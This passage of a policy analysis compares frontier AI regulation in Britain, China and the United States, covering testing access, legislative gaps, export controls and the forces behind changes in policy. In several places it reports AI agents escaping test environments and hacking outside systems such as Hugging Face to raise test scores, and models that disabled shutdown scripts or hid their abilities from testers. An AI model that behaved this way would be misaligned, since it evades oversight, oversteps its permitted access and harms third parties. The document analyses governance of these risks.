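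Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". But The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, so the skipped tests might have been a single decision by one company.

It soon looked less like an exception. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released several more models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from AISI until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The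 next day the British government said that AISI was evaluating the latest models.

AISI lost access and regained it in about six weeks, with no change in British law. Its access depended first on a company's decision and then on a foreign government's.

### Narayan's case against a bill

At Labour's conference in late September, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that his reasons were that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

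John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime, and it can avoid the problem by buying licences.

Even if Narayan were right about copyright, the law would only stop companies from training such models in Britain. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to American companies. British copyright law has proved hard to apply to training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its pictures, but dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

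Two weeks later Narayan sounded more willing to act. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said at Imperial College London on 12 October, though he would not "look to law alone". In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four. This is a good argument for building expertise, but the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors the right to enter any mill, and AISI has no equivalent right.

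The measures announced that day dealt mostly with Britain's defences. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would:

- extend two pilot schemes in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems;
- plan how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents;
- look at how to identify and report near misses;
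- and consider adding protections against AI risks, including loss of control, to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Narayan also told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no way to make them comply.

The cyber bill, then in the House of Lords, is the closest Britain has come to a binding response to the year's incidents. It tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. These duties fall mainly on the organisations that an AI agent might attack. If an American company's agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything.

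In the earlier example, a company's network-maintenance agent escapes three times from a test network before launch. The bill might cover the company as an IT provider, but escapes that harmed no customer would probably not count as a serious attack. A duty to report near misses could cover the escapes if ministers decided to place that duty on developers.

On 14 October Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said senior officials had admitted to the committee that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

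### Ten gaps

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee told the Labour government on 18 November that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Seven of the committee's 11 members were Labour MPs. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps, and the EU or an American state already had at least a partial rule for most of them.

| Gap in British law | Nearest rule in the EU or the United States |
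|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | California and the EU describe the severe risks but mostly let companies judge what is acceptable |
| No statutory power to get access to models | The European Commission can demand access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires audits |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | California makes large developers explain how they manage risks from internal use |
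| No safety evidence required before release | California requires a report with each new model, and the EU requires a risk assessment |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The EU and California require it, and New York will from January 2027 |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No dedicated rule, though the EU's frontier duties also cover models with published weights |
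| Inadequate liability and redress | The EU's revised product-liability law covers software, but only individuals can claim |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who report catastrophic risks |

The committee made recommendations on every gap, including the missing power to halt a deployment. That power would not work well alone. In the example of the escaping agent, an official could stop the launch in time only if the company had to report the escapes and AISI could examine the agent. The official would also need a standard for deciding whether three unexplained escapes in 50 runs were too many. Without one, the company would have a good chance of persuading a court that the order was arbitrary.

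The gap on internal use and containment is the most relevant to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. The committee also wanted a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar in form to the one British employers have had towards their workers since 1974. Such a duty still applies when the tests are out of date, although companies may not know exactly what it requires until a court rules.

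In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already found that no single body coordinated AI regulation and that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that used their systems. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress, so the pressure for a law came from people worried about present harms as well as those worried about catastrophe.

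Governments normally reply to a committee's report within two months, which here means by mid-January 2027, but Byrne got something close to an answer after 12 days.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He had just received a letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Though highly uncertain, they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

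Burnham also had a more immediate reason for concern. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reported that two days later Narayan advised people to open a second bank account as a precaution.

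Burnham proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and the use of AI for good. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the committee chair welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would accept them. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

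The principles overlap with several of the gaps the committee identified, but Burnham did not promise to put them into British law. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The next day Khan said that "Principles are not laws". The funding was more concrete. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

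Burnham's main hope was an international agreement. In September he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20, a group of large economies, met in Miami, where the United States would hand the presidency to the United Kingdom for 2027. Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in Manchester that November.

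The G20 is a sensible place to try, because both the United States and China belong to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. Yet the United States had rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit in February, and even a strong compact would bind companies only if governments passed laws. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027, which is a good argument for legislating at home in the meantime.

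### What a British law could achieve

The usual argument against a British law is that it would cover few of the leading AI companies. The Commons committee accepted that most advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. If Britain demanded too much, those firms could sell elsewhere, and British hospitals and businesses would lose tools that their competitors and attackers still had.

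Britain depends so heavily on American AI models that it has to be careful about threatening to ban them. In June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everyone. According to a University of Surrey paper, users in allied countries lost access without warning and did not regain it until Washington lifted the controls on 1 July. The paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts.

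Britain can regulate what AI companies sell there even if they are based elsewhere. Medicines made abroad need approval before anyone can sell them in Britain, and the EU's frontier duties apply mostly to American firms. Britain also has one frontier developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. OpenAI called for British legislation in 2026, so it presumably did not regard every possible law as a reason to leave, though it may have had a light one in mind. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047 while saying that it wanted federal rules.

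Britain's leverage depends on what it asks for. A law could probably get companies to give AISI a model a few weeks before its British launch, because this would be a small burden and the largest developers had mostly been doing it voluntarily. No company would abandon a model worldwide to keep its British customers, because that would cost far more than those customers are worth.

Even a right to test would have limits. If the US government again asked a company not to share a model with AISI, the company could obey both governments only by launching later in Britain, while the rest of the world used a model that AISI had not tested. Control over sales would also do little to stop an agent being tested in California from attacking a British network, and even less to control Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that recent Chinese models of this kind matched the hacking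 ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Britain could increase its leverage by acting with others. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Since August the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access from the same developers, so a British law requiring similar material would add little to the developers' work. A short bill of that kind could have stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5.1 to British customers before AISI had tested it.

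## China's AI rules over the same years

Since August 2023, a company has needed official clearance to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. No rule in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom gives officials as strong a check before release. The Chinese check mainly covers what the chatbot will write. As of early December 2026, China had guidance but still almost no binding rules on the risks of mass death or loss of human control.

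### One narrow measure at a time

China has no general AI law. Instead, its agencies have used powers from older cybersecurity and data laws to write a series of short rules, each for one kind of service. The lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which is also an office of the Communist Party.

The first of these rules, in force since March 2022, covers the algorithms that choose which posts, videos or products a user sees. If an algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must file a description of it with the CAC within ten working days of launch. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended the filing duty to tools that generate or alter text, images, voices and video, and required labels on output that might mislead the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced both sets of rules to the party's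 long-standing worries about online content. Mid-level officials, academics and policy researchers at technology companies then worked out much of the detail.

Regulators can write narrow rules quickly, especially when they can reuse existing tools. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, the EU had been negotiating its AI Act for two years.

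### What a provider must do before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the final text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 13 July 2023, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*. The measures require a provider to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every chatbot for the general public.

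The provider first tests its own model, following a February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which lists 31 risks. People check at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must give acceptable answers to 90 per cent. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The provider sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which may run its own tests before passing the file to Beijing.

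This procedure can delay a product's release. Baidu, the search company, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after receiving clearance. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. The CAC publishes the names of services that pass, but not the names of those it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them.

The 31 risks range from incitement against the state to discrimination, unfair competition and breaches of privacy. None concerns a model evading human control. Zou and Zhang likewise describe the 2023 measures as aimed at public-facing services, especially the safety of their content.

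The April draft would have been much harder to comply with.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Covered the development of products for the public | Exempts development and use that do not serve the public in China |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
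| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Assessment before launch | Every service for the public | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No separate fines; existing laws apply, and officials can suspend a service |

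Some of these changes only removed impossible demands, since nobody knows how to build a language model whose output is always true. The exemption for research was more of a choice. It let Chinese laboratories experiment freely, but it also meant that the measures did not cover a company's own tests, which is where the Hugging Face breach of 2026 began. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption.

### Labels, fines and enforcement

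Since 1 September 2025, AI providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Social networks must check for the hidden mark and warn users when they find it. Days before these rules took effect, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services (IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law*). The plan aims for new AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027.

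The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first national statute to deal with AI safety in general terms. Its new Article 20 supports AI research and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies, though it gives later AI rules a basis in statute. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the gravest security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. China Daily reported, while the amendment was still a draft, that companies could also lose their licences for serious offences. These penalties are for breaking the law's other provisions, so officials have little to enforce against a frontier developer under Article 20 alone.

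Enforcement has been frequent but hard to follow from outside. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, but it gave details of only a few. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October that enforcement had intensified, mainly over labels. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, names two of the products involved, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. Both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so large companies are not exempt. But without published reasons, competitors can't learn from such cases what the rule requires.

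### The AI law in successive plans

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among those it was preparing for the legislature, the second priority level after drafts it expected to submit that year. In May 2025, Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* noted that the law had not moved up. The legislature's plan for 2025 listed AI legislation as a preliminary project, according to BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*.

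The State Council's plan for 2026 promised, more emphatically than before, to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". But it no longer listed an AI law, either among the 14 drafts due for submission that year or in the longer list of drafts under preparation, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. The legislature kept AI in its own 2026 plan but had not published an official draft.

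Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, again promised to speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law. The British government had been making similar promises about its frontier AI bill for more than two years. The delay matters less in China, because agencies there already have powers that British regulators lack, and a general law would force ministries to settle who is in charge. Still, some Chinese proposals would have gone well beyond the existing rules. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model law that would require developers to get a permit for any kind of AI on a "negative list". A government that wanted to license frontier models could have started from that draft.

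### Loss of control in official texts

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for keeping AI under human control, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. Three documents from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, discuss the danger of losing that control more fully than any other official source. TC260 released one each September from 2024 to 2026.

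TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* listed among its ethical risks the future possibility that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download.

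The third version came out on 14 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether the technology could move beyond human foresight and control. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or hid their abilities from testers. It also describes models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to get better test scores, which closely matches the Hugging Face breach, although TC260 names no company. The framework has a separate risk category for such attacks, where an agent with a legitimate task decides to hack someone to finish it. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

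Within weeks, Chinese officials updated their technical advice to reflect that summer's incidents, but they didn't make the advice compulsory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said version 3.0 was "not mandatory" but was a benchmark that regulators may follow.

In China, providers may have to follow a document in practice even if it is not formally binding. The TC260 document with the 31 risks was not formally binding either, but a provider that ignored it had little chance of clearance. If the CAC asked for containment tests in the same file, part of Framework 3.0 would become binding in practice without any new law.

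Until then, the gap is wide. Suppose the company whose network-maintenance agent escaped from a test network three times is Chinese and plans to launch in two weeks. If it sells the agent only to other firms for internal use, the 2023 measures may not apply at all. If it offers the agent to the public, it has to wait for clearance, but the standard tests check the agent's answers and would probably miss the escapes. Framework 3.0 would advise the company to contain the agent properly, but the company could launch without doing so.

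Companies' promises do little to fill this gap. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and share more information about those models. The commitments are no more enforceable than the Seoul pledges.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that coordinates research and serves as a point of contact for foreign institutes. Like the British institute, it has no statutory right to examine a company's model.

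### Humanlike services and agents

Binding rules continued to advance fastest where the harm was to individual users. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for humanlike AI, such as chatbots that play a friend or lover. The draft would have required services to step in when a user showed signs of dependence or talked of suicide, and to remind people to take a break after two hours. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes three developments of July 2026, the measures on humanlike services, agents and AI ethics, as together marking a move from broad principles to detailed, operational rules. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some major platforms suspended their humanlike role-play agents while they reviewed the requirements.

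The new ethics review system relies more on companies. Ten agencies issued trial measures for it in April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces them to a system in which institutions are primarily responsible for reviewing themselves. A developer worried about a competitor's launch would face much the same temptation to skimp on safety checks as under the Seoul pledges.

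In September, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability under existing law for deepfakes, voice cloning and false AI output (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). That month, China also set up a channel with the United States for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI.

### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the banned items would include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government functions. The public comment period closed on 15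 November. In the meantime, exporters must register certain transfers.

The draft distinguishes between handing over a model and letting people use it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains how this would work:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
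| By running restricted technology on servers abroad | Needs a licence, with a simpler procedure if the Chinese company runs its own computing centre there |
| Through a new open-source release of restricted technology | Needs a licence, with a simpler procedure |
| From open-source releases or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |

The commerce ministry said one aim was to stop the misuse of AI, including systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. If that was the main aim, the exemption for online services looks odd, since a foreign attacker could use the same model through a website. The exemption is partly justified because a company can monitor its website and cut off a dangerous user, but can't recall downloaded weights. Because publishing weights online makes them available abroad, China's draft would come close to something Western law lacks,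 a dedicated rule for irreversible releases.

But the banned items suggest that officials were thinking at least as much about protecting state secrets and keeping a technological advantage. Reuters had reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported the official position that the revision was routine and not directed at any country. The authorities were not trying to end open releases. On 22 October, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Whether the controls ever restrain a dangerous model will depend on what officials ask before they grant a licence,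 and the proposal includes little public detail about that.

### Whether China was steadier

China's method of regulating AI was steadier than the West's. From 2022 to 2026, the same regulator relied on filing, assessment and labelling, and it added to its earlier rules, while Washington cancelled its main rule. Chinese officials' concern about loss of control also grew each year, including in 2025, when the American and French governments were playing down that risk.

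The strictness of the rules was much less steady. The CAC and its partner agencies dropped most of the April 2023 draft's toughest demands within three months. The general AI law lost priority in the legislative plans while the government pushed for faster adoption of AI, and then enforcement and rulemaking picked up again in 2026. These changes resemble the West's turn towards industry and partial return to regulation, but they were less visible than a president revoking an order because they took place in drafts, plans and campaigns.

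The steadiest part of the system also had the least to do with catastrophic risk.

| Measure | Force | What it adds on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and labels | Binding | Very little |
| 2023 measures on generative AI | Binding | A check before public launch, mainly on content |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | Statute without detailed duties for companies | A general call to monitor and assess risks |
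| AI Safety Governance Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | Guidance | Advice on loss of control, weapons and, most recently, agents that hack |
| Company commitments of 2024 | Voluntary | Safety teams and tests |
| Export controls of October 2026 | Draft, with interim registration | Possible control over some open-source releases |

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as the central goal of the three main early rules. The party wants that control whatever the state of the economy, so keeping these rules is weak evidence of what it would give up for frontier safety. A limit on dangerous models might slow Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones. In Framework 3.0, TC260 warns of catastrophe but calls promoting innovation and development the first priority. China also wants to lead the writing of global AI rules. On 6 November its legislature ratified the agreement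 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That aim gives the government a reason to look responsible, but not necessarily to restrain its own developers.

China's rules lasted because the same party remained in charge and still wanted them, not because of their legal form. The agencies that wrote the 2023 measures could rewrite them without a legislative vote, and a company would be unlikely to stop them in court. If the party's leaders decided that clearance was keeping China from leading in AI, officials could make the tests easier, and outsiders might not find out for months.

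The same discretion lets officials act without a specific law. Senator Gallego was probably right that Beijing would not tolerate a rogue agent it knew about. But China had no published rule that clearly required a developer to report an agent's escape from a test network, so officials might learn of the escape only after the agent had attacked someone.

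## What drove the swings: voters, companies, rivalry and party control

American policy on frontier AI changed direction three times. In 2023 the White House asked companies for promises and then for reports. President Trump ended the reporting in January 2025, but in 2026 his officials began demanding information again. The usual explanations are voters, AI companies, competition with China or the party in power. If one of these drove the changes, it should have shifted shortly before policy did.

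### Public opinion

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The figures below, in per cent, come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. The wording was slightly different in 2021.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
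|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points in the months when people were first trying ChatGPT and hearing experts warn about extinction. It hardly moved after that, while the federal government adopted a reporting requirement, dropped it and then began to regret doing so. Public opinion may have encouraged the shift toward binding rules in 2023, but it doesn't explain why the government moved away from them in 2025. The last survey ended shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it can't show whether the breach changed public opinion.

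Overall concern stayed flat, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Among Republicans, concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 per cent, while among Democrats it rose to 51 per cent. By February 2026 Democrats had also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Both changes would make sense if some voters take their view of AI from their party's leaders, or trust a regulator less when the other party appoints it.

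Most Americans already wanted a law on AI before the breach. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65 per cent of respondents and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May, 77 per cent of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI rules was extremely or very urgent (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Respondents could agree with that without accepting a trade-off, but a 2025 Gallup question cited by NOTUS included one, and 80 per cent supported AI safety even if it meant slower development.

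Very few people voted on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 per cent of respondents to an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent called AI the country's most important problem. This is probably why politicians could deregulate in 2025 against most voters' wishes.

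### The companies

OpenAI's position moved much more than public opinion did.

| When | What OpenAI wanted | What Anthropic wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A federal licence for the most capable models | Safeguards tied to capability, adopted by the company itself |
| 2024 | Federal rules instead of California's SB 1047 | Changes to SB 1047, then cautious support |
| 2025 | One light federal framework | Disclosure laws, state or federal |
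| June 2026 | Federal money for testing, but no approvals | Mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules, with evaluation before deployment | Slower development across the industry |

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In May 2025, he told another Senate hearing that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press. He asked for a single "light touch" federal framework and said it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules (The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*). Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order by then, so OpenAI was following Washington on this point at least as much as leading it.

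OpenAI changed its position again after its own accident, the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that in June 2026 the company supported evaluation and disclosure, but not a government office that could block a finished model's release. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 9 September, about two months after the breach, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory incident reports, independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". These gates could mean tests that a company has to pass, which would resemble the licence of 2023, or tests that it only has to run.

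Anthropic asked lawmakers for stricter rules over time, even though in February 2026 it dropped its own promise to pause. Its chief executive, Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company backed disclosure laws in 2025 because the risks were still too unclear to write good rules against. By June 2026 he thought they were clear enough. He proposed that outside experts test large models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and that the government be able to block a model that failed.

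Then, in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow down. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. This is a plausible argument about research, but a weaker one against the licensing agency Altman had proposed, which would have had three years to hire staff and learn its job before it faced a dangerous model.

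Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and critics in both camps suspected their motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to stop asking for permission. He said that if they didn't, their campaign was a bid for rules that would favour them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

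Amodei has a partial answer to Sacks. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so some kinds of coordination need the government's help. A company can still slow down alone, but Anthropic committed on its own only to giving outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Karpf may well be right that a slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead, but that doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, who were behind, supported it.

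Meta's position changed less. It did not sign the extinction statement in 2023, and it refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. In August 2025 it launched a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, to back state lawmakers friendly to the industry, Quartz reported.

### The money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. The two companies disagreed about SB 1047 in 2024, so a larger lobbying budget doesn't by itself show that a company opposes rules.

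The large campaign money came later. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and one national rulebook overriding state laws, launched in August 2025, so it can't have caused the revocation of January 2025 or the moratorium that failed in July. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to filings described in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two men had publicly backed Trump in July 2024, but Trump had promised the revocation seven months earlier.

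Leading the Future was also weaker than its announcements suggested. In April 2026 it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, and its main fund had reported no new donations for a whole quarter. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, add that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after staff objected. Announced totals may include pledges like that one, so the filings are more reliable.

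Public First, a network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. So by 2026, politicians who had feared the industry's money in 2025 could expect some help if they defied the industry.

### Rivalry with China

The argument from rivalry is that the country with the best AI will gain military and economic power, and that American safety rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this argument more persuasive when it published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best. Trump called the release a wake-up call.

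DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day that Trump kept his promise to revoke Biden's order. R1 strengthened the case for a decision he had already made, but it probably had more influence on what followed. At a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Altman rejected pre-release vetting and said that regulation should be sensible and "not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

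On 8 December 2025, three days before signing the order against state AI laws, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. If fear of China had driven policy, the administration should have been careful about what it let China buy. A shipment of advanced chips helps a Chinese laboratory far more than a reporting duty hinders an American one, though supporters of such sales say they keep China dependent on American technology.

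Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He has long supported export controls on chips, which slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones. If the controls work, the United States can use part of its lead for testing and still be ahead. Some safety rules also protect the lead directly. Amodei's proposal would make companies guard their model weights. Security researchers showed why that matters in September 2026, when they used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. A foreign intelligence service might have done the same. Amodei's argument is strong for security rules and quick tests, but weaker for a licence that delays a model by six months.

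The rivalry had not eased by 2026, when the administration moved partly back towards oversight. In mid-September Trump was still blaming a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and saying that only China was happy about it. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord. Voters seem to have found the argument about China less convincing than Trump did. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 per cent wanted to slow AI development to make sure it was safe, even if China got ahead. The question implied that slowing down would ensure safety, which probably raised the figure.

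### Two elections

AI was a minor issue in the 2024 election, and Trump's promise to repeal Biden's AI executive order was a small part of his platform, but the election led to the sharpest change in policy. His opponent, Kamala Harris, had announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, so she would very likely have kept the order, which gave the institute much of its work.

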